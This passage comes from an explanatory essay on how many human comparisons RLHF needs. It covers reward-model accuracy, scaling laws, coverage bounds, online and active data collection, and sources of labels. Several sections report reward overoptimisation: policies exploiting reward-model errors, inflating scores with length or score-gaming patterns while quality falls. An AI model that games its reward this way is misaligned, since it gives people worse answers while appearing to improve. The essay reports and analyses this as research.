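| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

On the closest pairs, both reward models did little better than chance. Meta's labellers also agreed with each other less on these pairs, so inconsistent labels explain part of the low accuracy. The safety model's overall accuracy is lower than its accuracy on "slightly better" pairs, which means the closest pairs made up a large part of the test set.

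Collecting more votes on a close pair may not settle which summary is better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from the summaries that OpenAI's labellers compared. In one, 22 people all rejected the same summary. In the other, the vote split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip. Those two summaries differed mainly in phrasing.

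Even when most people have a preference, it takes many votes to detect a small majority. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds for evaluations that compare models. If 60% of people prefer answer A, about 100 votes are enough to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. At 55% it takes about 400, and at 51% about 10,000. In one dataset of human judgments on generated code, 41% of comparisons had margins small enough to require hundreds or thousands of judgments.

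A reward model can learn from similar pairs, so it doesn't need hundreds of votes on each one. If labellers slightly prefer answers that begin with the conclusion, thousands of single votes on different prompts will reveal that preference as well as thousands of votes on one prompt would. The total still has to be large enough to distinguish a slight preference from noise, and an assistant's answers can vary in many ways besides where the conclusion goes.

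Developers can get a little more out of each label by using how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. Meta changed the loss to require a wider gap between the reward model's scores when one answer was labeled "significantly better" than when it was labeled "slightly better". This improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

### What each doubling buys

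OpenAI measured how much extra comparisons help on a single task. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries, and each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. *WebGPT* (2021), on a model that answers questions using a web browser, reports about 1.8 points per doubling.

When each doubling of the data adds the same gain, the number of comparisons needed rises quickly. At 1.1 points per doubling, a further 5 points would take about four and a half doublings, or 23 times as many comparisons. Starting from 64,000, that is about 1.5 million, close to the number Meta collected for a much wider range of tasks.

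Reusing the same comparisons does not seem to reduce the number needed either. Some models improve with many passes over a few hundred demonstrations, but Meta trained its reward models for only one pass over the comparisons because it found that longer training could lead to overfitting.

### Coverage

High accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful. The test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, but the policy will produce other kinds of answers. A reward model trained only on short answers has little basis for scoring long ones, no matter how many short ones the training data includes.

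Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a mathematical account of this. They describe each answer by $d$ numerical features and assume that its true score is a weighted sum of them, so that learning the reward means learning $d$ weights. They then ask how far a policy trained on $n$ comparisons falls short of the best possible policy. For a suitably cautious policy, leaving out some technical terms, the bound is

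$$\text{shortfall}\le C\,\Lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $C$ is a constant that depends on the range of the scores. The coverage term $\Lambda$ is small if the compared answers differ in the features that matter for the best answers, and large if they hardly do.

Because of the square root, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. Going from InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings to Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would reduce the bound by a factor of about 6.5, if each ranking counted as one comparison and everything else stayed the same. A tenfold improvement in coverage would reduce it more, without any extra labels. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

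The policy needs to be cautious because a reward model can overrate answers that appear in few comparisons. Suppose an unusual answer appears in one comparison and happens to win it. Nothing in the data counts against that answer, so ordinary reward-model training can give it the highest score the formula allows, and a policy that simply maximizes the score will choose it every time. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible answers in which such a policy falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. If the policy instead lowers the scores of rarely seen answers, its shortfall shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

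InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the supervised model has a similar purpose, and Zhu and colleagues see their result as justifying it. But their proofs assume that the features are fixed and known. Real reward models also learn their features, so the formula is a better guide to how the number of comparisons needed grows than to how many a particular model needs.

### Overoptimisation

Poor coverage becomes a more serious problem as the policy trains. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, optimising against the reward model improved the summaries at first, but then people's ratings fell, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

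Measuring the effect precisely would take huge numbers of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a fixed "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, they could use the gold model to check the true score at any point.

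They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. With $s$ as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-$n$ followed the curve

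$$R(s)=s(\alpha-\beta s)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how steeply the score rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. The best attainable gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, at $s=\alpha/2\beta$, so with half the $\beta$, a developer can optimise further and gain twice as much. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with $\log s$ in place of the second $s$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

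More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this point, although Gao and colleagues say that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other findings and may be peculiar to their setup. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many was much better. The improvement therefore came from the new information in the extra comparisons rather than from more training.

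A reward model trained on human choices would probably need more than 2,000 comparisons, because people are less consistent than the gold model, which always chose the answer with the higher score. The setup also leaves out any mistakes that labellers tend to make in the same direction, which would make a reward model wrong even if it predicted their choices perfectly.

For example, if longer answers usually win the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. That rule works well until the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the data, and then quality drops while the score keeps rising. OpenAI's researchers had seen this happen with InstructGPT models. Correcting the rule requires comparisons in which the longer answer loses.

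A penalty for drifting too far cannot fully replace more comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It could prevent the decline in the gold score but did not raise its peak, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds overoptimisation even in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

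### A square-root-logarithmic law

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of these answers suitable. The developer has $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, which is the largest KL divergence from the original policy that the developer will allow. The average gain in true reward over the original policy, $\Delta$, then satisfies

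$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm is the natural one. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so the developer can raise it only with both enough comparisons and hard enough optimisation.

The proof derives each limit separately. The original policy does not depend on the rewards, so the answers it picks are average ones. A standard inequality about entropy shows that a policy $K$ away from the original gains at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

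The data limit the policy's gain because they cover a limited number of answers. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ suitable answers that labellers have compared. The largest of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The proof applies the same argument with $1+2pM$ in place of $N$, where the extra 1 accounts for the option of no gain.

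The ceiling in this argument would be the same even if labellers could report the exact reward of both answers, rather than the 1 bit a comparison provides. Returns diminish because the best of a million answers is not much better than the best of a thousand.

With $p=1$ and a large enough divergence budget, 1,000 comparisons give a ceiling of about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, which about one answer in 20,000 reaches in a normal distribution. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the ceiling rises to about 5.4, which about one answer in 28 million reaches. A thousand times as many comparisons therefore raise the ceiling by about 1.5 standard deviations. Doubling it from 3.9 to 7.8 would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

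Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to the upper bound by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, comparing every pair, and choosing the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. With large enough numbers, this method comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the bound. It also works with noisy labels if the developer ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it won.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label comparisons. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, had a small model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using more prompts to get more comparisons. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.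 They varied the number of answers and recorded the highest gold score each proxy's choices reached.

Aouad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for the smallest proxy, using four functions of $M$. The line explained 99.2% of the variation with $\sqrt{\log M}$, 99.0% with $\log M$, 80.3% with $\sqrt M$, and 57.1% with $M$ itself. When they added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted this proxy very slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted slightly better. The experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence that they follow the square root of the logarithm.

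All the labels came from a model, and so did the scores that determined success. The tests only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, and didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. The theory also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, which leaves out most of what makes a real reward model useful, since it can learn from one answer about another. Trained reward models showed the same pattern, which is some reassurance that the law doesn't depend on this simplification.

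The fraction $p$ may explain why general assistants need so many comparisons despite the logarithm. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a rough measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the ceiling after 1,000 comparisons is only 1.5 standard deviations. A narrow task reaches 3.9 with the same number, but the general assistant needs 1,000,000 to get there. This fits past results fairly well. Hundreds of comparisons were enough for one simulated robot and tens of thousands for summarising Reddit posts, while Meta was still seeing improvement after more than a million for open conversation.

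### Why larger datasets help in some studies and not in others

Meta reported that the accuracy of Llama 2's reward models had not levelled off with the data it had, and expected more labels to improve them further. This is compatible with the new law, because a logarithmic curve never levels off. But each equal gain in accuracy requires doubling the number of labels, so continued improvement alone may not justify collecting more.

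Whether more data keeps improving accuracy also depends on the kind of question. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models with up to 72 billion parameters on growing amounts of data. Errors on adversarial test pairs fell steadily. On pairs with a definite right answer, larger models improved on more of the tests, while the smallest did not improve on any. On subjective questions, errors soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The quality of the added data matters too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding unchecked, unfiltered comparisons from a pool of 16 million brought almost no improvement.

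Two other studies seem to contradict Meta more directly, but much of their evidence concerns prompts rather than comparisons. The final stage of RLHF needs only prompts, so a developer can have more than enough of them and still have too few comparisons.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested both. They collected more than 200,000 prompts for training a policy with 9 billion parameters. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then hardly moved, even though the reward model's scores kept climbing. More data for the reward model, on the other hand, did help. They trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics problems and used them to pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. The choices kept getting better as the training set grew, and for a set of a given size, more problems helped more than extra solutions to the same problems.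 (These reward models learned from solutions marked right or wrong, so the result may not carry over fully to human preferences.)

Hou and colleagues also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, RLHF improved average scores on reasoning tests by 4.4% for the smallest policy and 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. They suggest that errors in the reward model may be why RLHF doesn't scale.

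*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, provides more direct evidence for that explanation. The researchers added 5 million new prompts to the million they already had. The overall test score was 37.7 with or without them. It peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. The reward model had rated the policy's answers above the reference answers for about 90% of the new prompts, but the researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score.

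The researchers then kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy seemed to have found fewer such tricks, and trained on mathematics and coding first. The overall score rose to 38.8. Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse. How long the policy kept improving depended on where its rewards came from. On tasks with an automatic check, such as running the code, it improved throughout training. It improved for about 2,800 steps on tasks where a reward model could compare the answer with a known correct one, but for only about 2,100 with an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. Adding prompts gave the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model without making that model any harder to exploit.

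Researchers measure success by the accuracy of the reward model or by the quality of the finished assistant. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* casts some doubt on Meta's assumption that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better assistant. For summarisation, a reward model trained on human judgments predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on AI feedback. Yet across the study's three tasks, AI feedback produced policies about as good as human feedback did on two and better on the third. Gaining 5 points of accuracy would take four or five doublings of the data at Stiennon and colleagues' rate, and may make no noticeable difference to the finished model.

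The best evidence on reward model accuracy and the best evidence on what happens after optimisation come from different settings. Meta had more than a million human judgments and reported how accuracy changed with their number, but did not isolate their effect on the finished assistant. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues measured what happens after optimisation, but used labels from models. Aouad and colleagues suggest a test with human preferences and real policy training as a next step.

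## Do the timing and choice of comparisons change how many are needed?

Developers can manage with far fewer comparisons if they collect them on the current model's answers and choose pairs that will reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In one test, fewer than 20,000 comparisons collected this way trained a model as well as 200,000 collected on the starting model's answers. But software stood in for human labellers in that test, and the evidence from real labellers is older and less precise.

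### How preference data goes stale

If a developer collects all its comparisons before reinforcement learning starts, both answers in every pair come from the supervised model. Many of those answers ramble or miss the point, so the reward model learns to score clear answers above muddled ones. The policy trains against those scores until nearly all its answers are clear. The reward model then has to rank clear answers against each other, but its training data contains hardly any such pairs. The old comparisons are still correct, but they concern answers that the policy no longer gives.

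Anthropic's researchers saw signs of this in 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores matched closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy's answers higher than the second did. The policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model, a form of overoptimisation. The researchers attributed this to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring answers.

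Demonstrations don't go stale in the same way. Training on a demonstration directly raises the probability of a particular answer, and a good story about a bear is worth imitating whichever model the developer is training. There is no reward model that has to extrapolate from it to answers nobody has read. A demonstration loses its value when the model can already write something as good, as happened with Llama 2. (Facts in a demonstration can also go out of date, but training the model has no effect on that.)

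### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons. Roughly once a week, it trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare that policy's answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. It then trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Because RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike, crowdworkers talked to several versions from different stages of training to keep the comparisons varied.

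Anthropic tested the effect of fresher data separately from the effect of more data. It trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first assistant's comparisons were mostly of answers from Anthropic's earliest models. The second took only a third of its comparisons from that set. Another third compared answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and the rest came from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is good evidence that newer comparisons can be worth more than older ones, though it comes from a single pair of training runs and covers only helpfulness. The experiment also didn't measure how many more of the older comparisons the first assistant would have needed to match the second.

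Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more labellers and they became faster. More than half of the total came in the last four batches. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model, and before each new round of training it gathered comparisons on the latest version's answers. Labellers began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones as the model improved.

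Fresh comparisons cover the kind of answer that matters, but they get harder to make and may show less clearly which answer is better. As Llama 2 improved, Meta's labellers rated a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure", and Meta's reward models did little better than chance on such pairs. Similarly, Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of the choices between early models' answers, but only 67% of those between answers from the weekly rounds.

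Old material can still be useful. Meta trained its third RLHF version only on answers that the second had written, and the third became worse at writing rhyming poems. When Meta brought back the best answers from all the earlier versions, the problem went away. Meta also kept other organisations' comparisons in its reward models' training data and saw no harm from them. So the problem with old comparisons seems to be what they leave out, and a developer can add new ones without discarding them.

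### Four ways to collect 200,000 choices

Weekly rounds are a compromise, since a developer could in principle update the model after every few comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared four schedules on the same task. It started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through instruction tuning but not RLHF. It used 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and collected one choice per prompt.

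A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, replaced the labellers. It scored both answers, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of choosing each answer, then drew the choice at random using those probabilities. The simulated labeller therefore sometimes picked the lower-scoring answer, as a person might.

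**Offline RLHF** is the traditional method, in which the starting model writes every pair of answers before any training begins.

In **periodic RLHF**, the developer pauses after every 400 batches of 64 prompts (25,600 choices) to train a new reward model on all the choices so far, and then a new policy from the original starting point. That policy writes the next set of answers. This is close to what Anthropic and Meta did. Shorter periods give better results but require repeating the whole training process more often.

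**Online RLHF** avoids the repetition by making small updates to both models after every batch of 64 choices. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and two of them, picked at random, go to the labeller. The reward model learns from the labeller's choice, and the policy then trains on that pair and on the answers with the highest and lowest estimated scores. The policy also trains on pairs from another 64 prompts that have no labeller choices, so it trains on up to 256 pairs for every 64 choices. The policy improved much less when it was updated directly from the choices, without a reward model.

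Earlier online methods had a serious flaw, in that the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. In the DeepMind method, the strength with which training pushes the policy towards answer $y$, after comparing it with $y'$, is

$$P(y\text{ beats }y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where the reward model supplies the probability. Without $\epsilon$, if $y$ has a 70% chance of winning, training pushes the policy towards $y$ with a strength of 0.2 and away from $y'$ with the same strength. The researchers added a small positive $\epsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge". If it were 0.01, the two pushes would be 0.21 and −0.19, slightly favouring both answers. With this change the policy kept improving, and the researchers didn't have to slow its training down.

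**Information-directed exploration** adds a way of choosing which two of the 16 answers to compare. The researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights and its own estimate of the reward. All of them learn from the same choices, so their estimates tend to converge for familiar kinds of answer and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm calculates how much the predicted probability of a win varies across the networks, and it sends the labeller the pair with the highest variance:

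$$\max_{y,y'}\ \text{Var}_z\left[P_z(y\text{ beats }y')\right]$$

Here $z$ runs over the 100 networks. The variance distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a close call. If all the networks give each answer a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the choice is probably a matter of taste. If half of them give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the labeller's choice will show which half is closer to the truth.

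One of the paper's examples asks whether a comment about getting 20% of our water from foods such as lettuce and melons is positive or negative in sentiment. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between those can only teach the reward model about wording. The pair with the highest variance was "Neutral." and "positive", where the choice shows which sentiment is correct.

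### What the DeepMind study measured

Asghari and colleagues tested each policy on 1,000 new prompts, using the simulated labeller to compare its answers with the starting model's. All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a reduction of more than 90%. Earlier work on choosing comparisons, which used a narrower range of prompts, had reported two- to fivefold reductions.

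The paper's best-known number, a thousandfold gain, is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and extended it. On these curves, a million choices with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. For this to hold, the offline curve has to remain accurate up to 5,000 times the largest amount of data in the experiment, and a 50-fold increase in the new method's choices (from 20,000 to a million) has to be worth a 5,000-fold increase in offline ones. I would treat the thousandfold gain as a hypothesis, unlike the tenfold saving, which is an experimental result.

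 The projection may turn out to be right, but no experiment has come near it.

The choices were simulated, so the result may not hold for human labellers. The same simulator made the training choices and judged the finished policies, so a policy that learned its quirks would score well whether or not people liked the answers. The simulator also has one fixed set of preferences, while real labellers disagree with each other and get tired. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be too complex for the policy to copy easily. This makes the result more likely to hold for people but doesn't prove that it will.

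Counting choices also leaves out how long each one takes. For another of the paper's examples, a reading comprehension question, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences, and the most informative was two explanations of several paragraphs each. A person would need much longer to compare the second pair. If the policy changes after every 64 choices, labellers must also be available throughout training, which is awkward for a developer that buys labels from a vendor in large batches.

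### Asking people only about the hard cases

Information-directed exploration chooses the pair, but it still sends every prompt to the labeller. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) skips the labeller for prompts where the reward model already seems reliable. For each prompt, the policy writes 20 answers, and each reward model in a group selects the one it scores highest. If the selections are widely spread, the prompt goes to the labeller. If they mostly coincide, the reward models supply the label. An automatic threshold splits each batch, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance what proportion to send to the labeller.

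The reward models' own labels train only the policy. If they also trained the reward models, early mistakes could reinforce themselves. The method also drops pairs that the reward models rate nearly equal, since their labels would be mostly noise.

The researchers compared AERO with online DPO, which requests a label for every prompt, and with SEA, an earlier method that, like AERO, uses a group of reward models. The scores below are win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model judges the answers.

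| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64,000 labels, 12.9% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 31,500 labels, 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64,000 labels, 8.8% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 27,300 labels, 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38,400 labels, 40.5% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 18,300 labels, 44.4% |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. It scored higher than online DPO, but on the two Llama models its scores were practically the same as SEA's. When Singhal and colleagues chose the same proportion of prompts at random, the policy did worse for any given number of labels, so the choice of prompts accounts for at least part of the saving. The labeller was again a reward model, which always chose the answer with the higher score. Disagreement between human labellers would make it harder to tell which prompts are worth labelling.

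A developer that already has many unlabelled pairs can instead have a general-purpose model label them all and have people correct its likely mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label two public collections, Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on those labels and sorted the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label. Near the bottom of the list, the scores contradicted the labels, which suggested that GPT-4o had made mistakes. The method automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom and sends the pairs just above them to people. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and GPT-4o's most reliable labels, counting each human label several times, and repeats the process.

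Human labels for 6% of the conversations raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs barely helped. Policies trained on the resulting data did slightly better than policies trained on the full set of human labels. For conversations, they won 58.1% of comparisons with the supervised model, against 55.7% for policies trained on the full set. For summaries, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%.

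These savings are probably too optimistic, because the human labels had been edited. Xu and colleagues considered many of the recorded labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. They used the edited labels both as the "human" corrections and as the standard for accuracy. The editing improved the policies trained on the full set, so it may have removed real errors. But it also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, and it required the complete set of human labels that the method is meant to make unnecessary. A developer without such a set would have to rely on its labellers' original answers.

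### Why on-policy comparisons should help

There is a theoretical reason to expect large savings from fresh data alone, even without any clever selection. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study a simplified form of DPO that collects a new batch of comparisons after each update. The first batch moves the policy closer to the ideal one. Its answers then resemble the ideal policy's more closely, so the next batch of the same size is more informative, and so on. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic terms, the numbers of comparisons needed are

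$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Here $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one, and $\varepsilon$ is the final distance the developer will accept. $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy's answers cover those of the ideal policy. The offline figure is for the worst case.

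With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline method needs about 1,000,000 comparisons, while the on-policy method needs about 39,000, in roughly four rounds of 10,000. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons the offline method needs for each improvement in precision. In the on-policy method, it increases the number needed per round, but only a few rounds are needed.

The formulas agree with the DeepMind study that the saving grows as the developer aims for a better policy. They disagree about what happens eventually. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the first term in the on-policy formula takes over, and the ratio between the two methods settles at $C/R^2$, which is 400 in this example. The curves behind the thousandfold projection have no such limit. (The comparison is loose, since the theory measures distance from an ideal policy and the experiment measured win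 rates.)

Under a slightly stronger assumption, Kim and colleagues find that a developer should collect large batches of comparisons at the start, when coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and large ones again at the end, when it wants precision. Meta's batches, by contrast, grew every week. Kim and colleagues also show that careful selection can partly replace repeated collection. If half of each batch consists of answers chosen in advance to cover all the features that affect the reward, two rounds are enough, and $C$ drops out of the formula. This requires knowing the features, and developers of real assistants don't know them.

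Both methods need a first batch of at least about $C$ comparisons, and $C$ can be enormous if the starting model hardly ever writes a good answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving the policy a bonus for answers that differ from their alternatives in ways that few past comparisons have covered. The bonus keeps the policy from abandoning a kind of answer after a few unlucky results. Choosing the most informative pair out of 16 answers doesn't solve the same problem, because an answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts will almost never be among the 16.

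## Which people supply the prompts, demonstrations and comparisons?

Developers get human data from academic datasets, paid labellers, volunteers, web forums, their own users and, increasingly, professionals who set difficult tasks. They often split the work between these groups. For example, customers wrote most of the prompts behind InstructGPT's rankings, and labellers did all the ranking. Users know what they want from an assistant and labellers have to guess, but a developer can screen labellers, instruct them and check their work.

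### Datasets that researchers already had

The cheapest demonstrations come from academic datasets reworded as instructions, such as those used to train FLAN and T0. The datasets' existing labels, such as whether a film review is positive, become the answers.

OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. But InstructGPT had also been through RLHF, so a fairer comparison is with OpenAI's supervised model, which had not. Labellers preferred the FLAN version to that model 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time.

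Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for these results. First, academic datasets favour tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the datasets have less varied inputs than real users provide. However, the test favoured OpenAI's data, because the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as many of the training prompts. FLAN might have been better for a task such as sorting film reviews. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the most broadly capable model would learn from both kinds of data.

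### Paid labellers

To get its first instructions, OpenAI asked its labellers for three kinds of prompt:

- For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied.
- For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction along with several worked cases.
- For "user-based" prompts, they worked from the waiting list for OpenAI's service, where applicants had described what they wanted to use it for.

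When labellers wrote answers to customers' prompts, they had to infer what the customer meant, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

To compare answers, labellers need a screen that shows them together. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces one that Anthropic used in 2022. The labeller marks a preference between the model's two replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other, with no middle option for a tie. The labeller can also write notes and rate the whole conversation. When labellers judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they chose. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a choice of one reply or the other before training its reward model.

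The chosen reply may still be bad. If both replies get a date wrong, the labeller picks the one that is better in other respects.

Labellers who write their own prompts know what they meant, but they may favour a reply that agrees with them. Lambert credits John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's researchers, with inspiring the question of whether someone else should judge the replies. A separate judge would make long conversations impractical, because the person chatting would have to wait for the judge's verdict before sending each new message.

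Labellers may also lack the knowledge to judge answers to a stranger's prompt. A user who asks about a rare tax rule or an obscure programming library will often understand the subject better than the labeller comparing the answers.

### Volunteers and employees

Some organisations used volunteers or their own employees instead of hiring labellers. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, recruited 13,500 volunteers around the world to produce OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with preference data. The software company Databricks asked its own employees to write both the instructions and the answers for a dataset called Dolly (Ma, Li and Shang, 2024, *Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets*), and offered prizes to the 20 best contributors. They wrote about 15,000 demonstrations, slightly more than OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

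Volunteers make the data more varied. OpenAssistant's 66,497 conversations cover 35 languages and average about five per volunteer. By contrast, 143 people made the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, an average of more than a thousand each, and all were in English.

A developer can't easily get volunteers to write 5,000 questions about contract law, or to come back every week to judge a new model's answers. The OpenAssistant volunteers also wrote the replies themselves, which works well for demonstrations but means that the comparisons are not on-policy, because the replies being compared don't come from the model being trained.

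### Forums

Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange already have prompts with several answers each, and users' votes show which answers they liked. If one answer has 40 votes and another has 3, a developer can record the first as preferred without paying a labeller. Developers can also use votes to choose demonstrations, as Zhou and colleagues did for LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange answers. Reddit has the same kind of votes, and in 2020 OpenAI used Reddit users' summaries of their own posts as demonstrations.

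Votes depend on more than quality. An answer posted within an hour of the question has had longer to collect them than one posted a year later, and on Reddit a good joke can outscore a correct reply. A developer can deal with timing by keeping only the pairs in which the newer answer has more votes despite having had less time to collect them, but the jokes are harder to remove. Forum answers are also written by people, so these comparisons are off-policy in the same way as OpenAssistant's.

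### Users

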